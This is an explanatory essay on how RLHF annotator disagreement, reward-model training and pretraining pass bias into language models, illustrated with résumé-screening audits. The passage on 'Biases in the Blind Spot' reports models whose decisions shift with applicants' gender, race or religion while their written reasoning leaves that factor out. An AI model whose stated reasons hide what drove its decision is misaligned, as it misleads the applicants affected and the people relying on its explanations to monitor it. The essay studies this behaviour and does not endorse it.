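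Ali and colleagues report an agreement score of about 0.38 for toxicity ratings among women, and the same score among men. This means that women disagreed with other women about 62% as much as they would have if their ratings were unrelated to the answers. The score was 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White participants and 0.44 for Black participants. By the same calculation, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators, where chance would give 50%, comes to about 0.46.

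Knowing a person's sex barely helps predict their verdict when the gap is as small as in the earlier example, where 40% of women and 35% of men called an answer toxic. Two women picked at random would agree 52% of the time, and a woman and a man would agree 53% of the time.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this kind of prediction on a larger scale. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had made 147,648 judgements of the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. They then trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to predict how a particular person would judge a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number for that person, or both.

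The demographic details helped a little when the model had already seen other judgements by the same person. The identification number helped much more, and adding the demographic details to it didn't help further. When the model had to predict the judgements of people it had never seen, the details were almost no help. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the details improved predictions mostly for people whose combination of characteristics nobody else shared, and only a little for people with common profiles. The model had used the profile to identify the individual, so it learned the habits of one person who happened to be, say, a Hispanic woman in her forties with a college degree.

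*PluriHarms* (2026), which collected American annotators' ratings of how harmful prompts are, also found that predictions tailored to the individual were more accurate than predictions of the consensus. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a review of several datasets in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation in their judgements.

All of this is consistent with the finding that women's and men's feedback produced different models. Training averages over many ratings, so a difference between groups that is too small to help predict an individual's ratings can still change the model. But balancing demographic groups does not reliably balance opinions. Two companies could recruit teams with the same proportions of women, graduates and conservatives and still get noticeably different preference data because they hired different individuals.

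Demographics may explain differences between annotators better on some subjects than on others. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research in which identity mattered most when the text concerned the annotator's own group, for example when LGBTQ+ people judged homophobic comments. If the same is true for employment, group differences would be easiest to find in older people's ratings of answers about older applicants, or disabled people's ratings of answers about disability.

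### Ratings that do not stay the same

Some disagreement among annotators may not reflect their opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings used in RLHF are not real preferences. They draw on sixty years of survey research, starting with a 1964 study in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and replied to be cooperative. Others formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

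Annotators also seem to be inconsistent. One person in the PRISM dataset rated an identical exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Three pairs are too few to establish a general rate, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

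Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict. They measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Because developers often have only a few ratings per item, the researchers also repeatedly sampled five annotators and took their majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. They report that leaving out the less consistent half reversed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

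Part of this effect may come from any change in who votes, since an appendix reports 17 reversed prompts when only the more consistent annotators vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. The measure of consistency is also questionable, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates a sensible question about privacy at 5 and a request for stalking advice at 95 would look inconsistent by this method despite drawing a reasonable distinction, so some of the supposedly unreliable annotators may have been distinguishing more carefully between prompts.

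Race, sex, age, education, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms annotators, so a developer could not avoid it by recruiting different kinds of people. Inconsistency also does not explain away the group differences in Ali and colleagues' experiment. Random answers normally make two groups look more alike, which suggests that the true gap between women's and men's views of toxicity could be wider than the ratings indicate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

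Working conditions might also affect ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressed or distressed annotators may come to reward different answers, such as more comforting ones. If a whole team is under the same pressure, its judgements could shift in the same direction, and averaging the ratings would not cancel the shift. Trade unions and journalists have reported that annotators are overworked, so the hypothesis is worth testing, but so far there is only a plan for an audit and no results.

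### From ratings to résumés

None of these researchers asked a model to choose between job applicants. Ali and colleagues came closest by collecting ratings of stereotypical bias, which they defined for participants as beliefs about a person's abilities and interests based on gender. The belief that payroll work suits women would count. Men were less inclined than women to see such bias in an answer. But the researchers trained their models only on the ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, so we can't tell from the experiment whether men's feedback would make a model more tolerant of stereotypes about work, let alone whether it would change Danielle Reed's chances of an interview.

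In the same study, training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness also reduced toxicity, by about 0.15, so feedback on one quality carried over to another. But the differences between groups did not detectably carry over. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings showed no significant difference in emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness showed none in toxicity. If the annotators' identity makes no detectable difference to a related quality in the same kind of conversation, it seems less likely to affect a choice between two payroll administrators. A small effect could have gone undetected, though, and a preference about gender might carry over to hiring more readily than one about tone.

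A direct test would not be expensive. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000, used small open models, and published their code and data. Other researchers could retrain one copy of a model on women's ratings and another on men's, give both the same pairs of résumés, and compare how often each picks Danielle over Daniel.

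## What does a reward model learn from people who disagree?

Developers usually combine all the annotators' comparisons into one dataset and fit a single reward model to it, so the model gives each answer one score even where annotators disagreed. Ali and colleagues instead trained a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings.

Suppose a large team of annotators sees the recruiter's question about Reed and Novak. Answer A recommends Danielle Reed for her six years in payroll, and answer B recommends Sam Novak for the accounting degree. Most of the team, 80%, lean towards experience and pick A three times in four. The other 20% care much more about qualifications and pick A only one time in ten. If everyone judges the same number of comparisons, the share that A wins is

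$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.62$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 62% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.49 points, the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly will score A about 0.49 points above B.

The score holds less information than the comparisons. The lead would also be 0.49 if every annotator found the choice difficult and picked A 62% of the time, so the score doesn't show whether the team was divided or unsure. It also barely reflects how strongly the minority objects. If the 20% picked A only once in a thousand comparisons, A's share would fall from 62% to 60%.

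*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of people slightly favour an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The majority would score that answer 1, the minority would score it −10, and everyone would score the alternative 0.5. The offensive answer has the lower average score, −0.1, but it wins 56% of the comparisons because a mild preference and a strong one each count as a single choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. A developer would at least need to know which comparisons came from the same person.

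### How 62% becomes 99%

Reinforcement learning can turn this modest lead into near-certainty. If training finds the best possible balance between high scores and the penalty for leaving the starting model, the odds that the model gives A rather than B are

$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(A \mid x)}{\pi_0(B \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is a rearrangement of the equation behind DPO. The first fraction on the right is the starting model's odds, and exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets. The formula divides the lead by β, the strength of the penalty, so a weaker penalty magnifies the lead. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.49 becomes 4.9.

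Suppose the starting model is equally likely to recommend either applicant. At β = 1, the trained model's odds of recommending Reed are exp(0.49), or 1.63 to 1, so it recommends Reed 62% of the time and reproduces the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 134 to 1, so it recommends Reed 99% of the time, and the 20% who preferred Novak have almost no influence on what recruiters see.

According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often a model that started from equal odds would give answer A at different values of β.

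| Share of comparisons that A wins | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 62% | 62% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". With no penalty, the model gives the majority's answer every time, even if the majority is only 51%. They also show that a perfect reward model would not solve the problem, because the starting model's odds are part of the formula. If the starting model were four times as likely to recommend Novak as Reed, a strong penalty (β = 1) would preserve that bias, and the trained model would recommend Reed only 29% of the time even though she won 62% of the comparisons. A weak penalty (β = 0.1) would exaggerate the majority's view, and the model would recommend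 her 97% of the time.

These calculations assume that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model has learned the 62% exactly, that training reaches the ideal balance, and that the finished model picks answers at random according to their probabilities. In practice, hundreds of annotators rarely judge the same pair, so a reward model has to estimate the lead from similar cases. Developers also stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the distortion but can't eliminate it, because the training objective is itself distorted. Some developers rescale the scores first, so the same β can mean a stronger penalty in one training setup than in another.

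Trained models show this kind of narrowing. Slocum and colleagues used DPO to train a version of Mistral 7B, an open model, and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The stories repeatedly used the same name and gender for the doctor and the same family relationship.

Whether the narrowing does harm depends on why people disagreed. Slocum and colleagues used a public dataset in which annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this is probably noise. If the annotators who picked Novak misread the résumés, a model that recommends Reed 99% of the time has corrected their mistakes, but if they had a reasonable view about the value of a degree, the model has discarded it.

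Amplification could also enlarge a name bias. Suppose a reward model's scores correspond to a 52% share for recommending Reed when the résumé says Danielle and 48% when it says Daniel. At β = 1, the callback gap would be 4 percentage points. At β = 0.1, the rates would be 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. If Reed were clearly the stronger applicant, with shares of 90% and 88%, both rates would be close to 100% at β = 0.1, leaving almost no gap. This example is invented, but it suggests that an audit using closely matched applicants could find a large gap where one using unequal applicants found none.

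### When there are more than two answers

When annotators are split between two answers, a reward model can represent any split by the gap between the answers' scores. With three or more answers, one set of scores often can't reproduce all the splits, so the model can only approximate them. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO then ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers an answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

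In their example, a third of annotators strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Medium summaries rank first, although nobody feels strongly about them and both other lengths have a higher average score. Similarly, if some annotators firmly favored Reed, some firmly favored Novak, and some mildly favored interviewing both, "interview both" could win.

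The Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators see. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much each political group liked each option, then calculated how the ranking would change if some options were compared more often than others. The order changed for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option changed for 136. A company could therefore change how its reward model ranks answers by giving the same annotators different answers to compare.

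### Whose opinions the scores resemble

The algebra shows that a majority's view can dominate, but not whose view dominates in practice. To investigate this, researchers can give a trained reward model a question with several possible answers and read the score it assigns to each. This is simpler than questioning a chatbot, which may refuse to answer or answer inconsistently.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with people who answered 493 Pew survey questions on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. Elle converted each model's scores for the answer options into percentages and measured how similar they were to the percentages of people who chose each option, overall and in 60 demographic groups. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of percentages are identical, and 0 means they are as different as possible.

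The level of similarity depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, the best of the seven scored 0.93 against all respondents together and the worst 0.73. But the order of groups from most to least similar was largely the same from model to model. Across the Pew groups, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 no relationship. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age, but only 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for US citizenship. The scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from those of some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

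Less-educated Southerners are unlikely to have supplied most of the training data for seven different reward models, so the result may partly reflect how spread out each group's opinions are. Reward scores have no fixed scale, and a model whose scores are close together will produce nearly equal percentages for every option. Such a model would look most like the most divided group, whatever that group believed. If several of the seven models had scores this close together, they would rank the groups similarly without having learned anyone's opinions. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

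Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a demographic description to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female" or an instruction to answer as a woman. The descriptions had very small effects, and most models matched a group's opinions better without them. On a test of stereotypes, the descriptions made two models more likely to favour the stereotype and one less likely. Developers therefore can't rely on a sentence in the prompt to fix a reward model that represents a group badly.

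### Stereotypes that cancel out

Tests of stereotypes are closer to hiring than surveys of opinion on public questions, because they measure what a model associates with a group. In Elle's tests of the seven models, some usually gave the stereotyped answer the highest score, while others favoured answers such as "unknown". The models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about women or Hispanic people.

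*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested a larger and more recent set of 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models. The rest were language models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores. In one test, each model scored two continuations of a short text, one stereotyped and one contradicting the stereotype. Twelve of the 16 dedicated reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and 12 favoured occupational stereotypes. None significantly favoured the contradicting continuation in either category. On race, seven leaned towards the stereotype and seven away from it.

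An overall average can hide bias in individual categories. Skywork-8B, one of the most downloaded reward models, gave the higher score to the stereotype in about 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, but only 43% for race and 40% for religion. The figure for all pairs was 51%, which looks neutral. A company that checked only that total would miss the bias on gender and occupation, the categories that matter most when a recruiter asks about a payroll administrator called Danielle.

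A second test of gender bias, which used sentences about people at work that differed only in the pronoun, often gave different results from the first. ArmoRM-8B, another popular model, scored "she" and "he" almost equally. In the first test, it had favoured the gender stereotype in about two-thirds of pairs, the most of any of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined closely. Skywork-8B gave the male version the higher score in 73% of cases, but adding an instruction to complete the sentence reduced this to 61%. Two of the five models favoured the female version. All five are strong models trained on partly overlapping preference data, so these differences suggest that the data alone doesn't determine the direction of a bias.

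A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B leaned against stereotypes more than the other four models, but in 56% of cases it scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotyped one that fitted the context. It behaved much more like the others when the researchers instructed it to continue the text, so the result depended partly on how they posed the task.

### Applicants who write in a dialect

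An applicant's wording, like their name, can indicate their background. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models handle African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. They then used software to convert the prompts and answers into African American Language and ran the test again.

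All 17 reward models became less accurate, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the worst cases. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some errors were serious. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model gave the higher score to a refusal. When the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that disclosed the number. All 17 also tended to score a reply in mainstream English above the same reply in African American Language, even when the user had written in African American Language.

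The conversion software may explain some of this, because a reward model might mark down any text that reads oddly. Speakers of the dialect judged that the software preserved meaning well, but rated its conversions only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. But those texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, unlike what reward models normally score. Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell partly because preference data contain little African American Language. If so, a reward model could handle the dialect badly even if annotators did not dislike it.

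*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that the direction of the bias also varies with the task. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to a problem worded in either mainstream English or African American Vernacular English. On average, the answer scored higher with the mainstream wording for questions about algorithms and with the dialect wording for logic and planning, with no significant difference for mathematics. All of the effects were small. When the models scored isolated words or word fragments, those found only in dialect texts scored higher, so the bias can't be explained simply by lower scores for dialect vocabulary.

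These differences may matter less than the loss of accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured. Bradley-Terry training compares two answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave its predictions unchanged. The comparisons therefore don't determine how scores for two differently worded prompts should relate, and a difference between them cancels out in the formula for the trained model. But if the reward model ranks two answers to the same prompt in the wrong order, that error remains, and the language model would learn it during reinforcement learning.

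### "I am a woman"

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put a statement such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" before an answer and checked whether the reward model's output changed. They trained their own reward models, mostly on advice from Reddit. They treated the comment with more upvotes as the better answer, so the judgements came from ordinary users rather than annotators.

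One reward model, built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a forum about legal problems, scored an answer beginning "I am a woman." above the identical answer beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and above the same answer with no added statement 99% of the time. It scored "I am black." above "I am white." in 79% of cases. The statements could also outweigh the quality of the advice. Adding "I am a woman." only to the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy from 79% to 61%.

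They repeated the test on a forum where people ask for advice about human resources. The average effect was smaller there, but when the better answer began with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman.", accuracy fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. These statements seemed to describe the adviser, and readers may trust someone who seems to speak from experience, so the result doesn't mean that the model would favour a woman who applied for a job.

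By contrast, reward models trained on data from Anthropic, where a language model had written the answers, usually gave higher scores to answers without a statement. They also tended to score "I am white." above "I am black." The direction of the bias therefore depended on the training data.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the bias was already in the language models they used to build the reward models. Before any preference training, they prompted several of these language models to choose between answers. The models had different preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, their preferences became much more alike, with "woman" and "black" generally ahead. Kumar and colleagues conclude that reward models acquire this bias mainly from the comparisons. This is supported by their finding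 that adding copies of the comparisons with randomly assigned statements greatly reduced the bias's effect on accuracy.

### The same comparisons, different values

Not all reward models seem to converge in this way, so a model's leanings may be a poor guide to the preferences in its data. The main evidence comes from Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026). *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* first compares two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one starting from Llama and the other from Gemma, Google's family of open models. As answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest.

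To test whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing ever. They scored every word on a list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency (individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words such as "friends" and "family"). For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words.

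Gemma-based and Llama-based models differ in degree. Among their ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had an average of five about communion and none about agency. Llama-based models averaged 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency, so they also ranked love and friendship near the top.

The same contrast appeared in the language models before they were turned into reward models. Llama gave agency words a higher probability than Gemma did, and Gemma favoured communion words. This was true of both the assistant versions and the base models. The base model result matters because earlier annotators could have influenced the assistant versions during post-training, but no annotators had influenced the base models.

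In a controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues then built reward models from the assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same 77,000 comparisons and identical settings. They saved a copy after every 1,000 steps of training. The gap in values was widest at the beginning and narrowed over the first few copies, as the Llama-based model began to score words such as "families" higher and the Gemma-based model did the same for words such as "choice". The gap stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and remained until the end.

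They also varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. More comparisons brought the two models closer, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the difference. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did and still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A striking gap also persisted between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their method was designed to preserve the starting model's language abilities and may have preserved its values as well.

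The experiment has limits. Christian and colleagues trained small reward models and adjusted only a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole network, which may leave more of the starting model in place. Most of their tests used single words, and preferring "freedom" to "love" is very different from deciding whom to hire for a payroll job. Still, the two kinds of value resemble stereotypes of men as ambitious and women as caring. One answer might recommend Reed because she "delivers results", and another because she "gets on with everyone". Two reward models could rank these answers differently even if they learned from the same people.

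The results from Kumar and colleagues and Christian and colleagues may seem to conflict because they describe different situations. Reddit votes on comments that sounded like a particular kind of person were apparently consistent enough to override what the language models had learned before. General preference data may contain little evidence about whether freedom is better than love, so the starting model's associations survive. If this explanation is right, annotators would have more influence on subjects that come up more often in their comparisons. Nobody has tested this directly, but annotators could well have little influence on hiring.

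Other evidence suggests that the starting model affects a reward model's biases. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a reward model's family, such as Llama or InternLM, was a better predictor of how well it avoided stereotypes than its rank on RewardBench. In Elle's tests of dialect, one reward model built on Llama 8B favoured mainstream English on average, while the equivalent built on a version of Llama 8B already trained to follow instructions favoured the dialect.

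Pretraining can therefore affect a finished chatbot in two ways. It shapes the starting odds in the formula, as Xiao and colleagues point out, and it can shape the scores, because a reward model begins as a copy of a language model. Weakening the penalty reduces the influence of the starting odds but magnifies any bias in the scores. At β = 0.1, a 0.1-point lead in score inherited from pretraining would turn even odds into 73% to 27%.

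A reward model may favour men for a job even if its annotators did not, because the preference could have come from pretraining or from the choice of answers that annotators compared. To attribute it to the annotators, researchers would have to change only the annotators and keep the starting model and the answers the same. As a simpler first check, a developer can have the starting model choose between the same pairs of answers, as Kumar and colleagues did. If the starting model already shows the bias, recruiting different annotators may not remove it.

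## Which applicants do current language models favour?

A preference in a reward model matters to Danielle Reed only if it affects the finished model's decisions. Researchers test for this with paired-résumé audits, and many compare their results with experiments on human employers.

### The human benchmark

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Half had distinctively White names, such as Emily Walsh, and half had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.67. A White name brought as many extra callbacks as about eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback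 rate by 2.3 points for White applicants but only 0.5 for Black applicants, which widened the gap.

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent far more applications, over 83,000, for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, for an impact ratio of about 0.92. Men and women did equally well on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Racial discrimination also varied between companies, and a fifth of them accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. An applicant ignored by one of those companies could still try a fairer one, which would be harder if most employers used the same model.

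Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, misquote Kline and colleagues' 2.1-point gap as 1.6 and conclude that one language model had a larger racial gap than human employers. The 1.6 may come from one of Kline and colleagues' tables, where it is the gap for a reference group of men under 40 who listed no clubs, pronouns or associate degree. If the headline figure of 2.1 is used instead, the model's gap is level with the employers'.

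### An early result from another kind of model

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that language models usually favoured résumés with White-associated names. They tested three embedding models rather than chatbots. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers put first names associated with Black or White men or women on more than 500 résumés, then checked which versions came closest to each of more than 500 job descriptions. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages don't measure how large the preference was in each test.

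The result also depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan compared. Their main test reflected the fact that White names are more common in the United States. When they instead matched White and Black names by their frequency in text, the group that most tests favoured could change. Shorter résumés, in which the name makes up more of the text, produced 22.2% more biased outcomes.

Software that searches résumés by similarity may well behave like this. But the developers trained these models to recognise which texts belong together, not to produce answers that people prefer. We can therefore infer little about chatbots from the 85.1% figure, and nothing about the effect of human feedback.

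### Fourteen models and a one-word answer

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models that do answer questions. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and invented four pairs of applicants for each, which made 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Each model acted as a hiring manager, saw one applicant at a time, and had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

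Only the pairs with different answers affect the callback gap. If *N* is the number of pairs, *a* the number in which both applicants got a yes, *b* the number in which only the White-named applicant did, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{a+b}{N} - \frac{a+c}{N} = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

Across 24,024 pairs of applicants, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. If the racial association of a name made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, and a result this lopsided would almost never occur by chance.

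The gender comparison had 48,048 pairs, because the researchers compared a man with a woman once using White names and once using Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.92 percentage points.

The table gives the results for all 14 models. Positive numbers mean the model favoured White-named or male applicants. An asterisk marks gaps that remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many models.

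| Model | Year | Share of "yes" answers in the race test | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
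| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

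Seven of the 13 later models favoured Black-named applicants, and the other six showed no clear racial gap. Nine of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, and none clearly favoured men.

Most of these gaps are small, but a gap in percentage points can mislead when models advance such different shares of applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio for race is about 0.98, much closer to equality than the human employers' 0.92, but it rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often than White-named ones. Claude 3 Haiku advanced only a quarter of applicants, so its 5.8-point gap gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79. An employer who screened with it would have interviewed roughly four men for every five equally qualified women.

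A model may still respond to names when its gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%), twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. These differences were split almost equally between the two directions, 1,382 to 1,421, so they nearly cancelled out. Some may have come from random variation between runs, and some from individual names rather than the race they suggest. The balance does not help an applicant who was rejected under one name but would have been advanced under another.

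That model advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same advertisements, instructions and method of building profiles. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is many times larger than any gap between groups in the table.

### Is it a change between generations?

Gao and colleagues found that the 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White-named applicants and men, while its successors showed no such preference or the opposite one. They describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their results include only one model from 2023, so its preferences may not have been typical of its generation.

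In an earlier audit, language models generally rated women moderately above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately above White ones, which contradicts the idea that models of that period generally favoured White men. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, then asked eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, which all came out by 2023, to rate each applicant from 1 to 5. The racial differences were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral.

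GPT-3.5 therefore favoured opposite groups in the two audits. Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, gave it only the résumé, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. Possible explanations that remain include differences in the occupation, in whether the model gave a rating or a yes-or-no answer, and in the version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated several times.

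Gao and colleagues also report that models with a larger racial gap tend to have a larger gender gap in the same direction, and suggest that a common training method produced both. In their tables, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3 across the 13 models tested on both, and roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Whatever caused the gaps did not affect race and gender equally. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no clear racial preference, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest preference for Black-named applicants and a modest one for women.

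### Reasons that leave out the reason

In the payroll example, the chatbot recommended Reed and added a paragraph of reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading such explanations would reveal bias in seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers first had a language model read a few applications and list features that might affect a decision. For each feature, it then wrote two versions of every application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. The models under test decided whether to interview each applicant and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers counted a feature as an unmentioned bias if it changed significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the changed decisions.

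Five of the seven models had an unmentioned bias towards women, and five had one towards applicants with Black-coded names. The effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description had no language requirement.

A model's written reasons can change to fit its decision. When Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about the applicant's religion to a loan application, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer. Its reasoning treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable, given the applicant's credit record, in the other. Neither version gave religion as a reason, so someone who read only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that religion had affected the decision.

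Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often. Its reasoning about one applicant included "Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)". A monitor could flag a sentence like that, but mentioning race doesn't necessarily mean that race influenced the model, and Grok sometimes called such details irrelevant.

The hiring test used only one job, in software engineering. Men dominate that field, so the preference for women might be weaker or absent for nurses or payroll administrators. Because a language model wrote the paired applications, some pairs may have differed in more than the intended feature. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed features for that reason, but it won't have caught every case.

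### What happens to a summary

A yes-or-no audit also misses bias in text that a model writes for someone else to read. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly one million résumé summaries. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The first three sentences of a summary had to state facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how well the applicant suited the job. The researchers told the models to use neutral pronouns, and almost none of the summaries contained the applicant's name.

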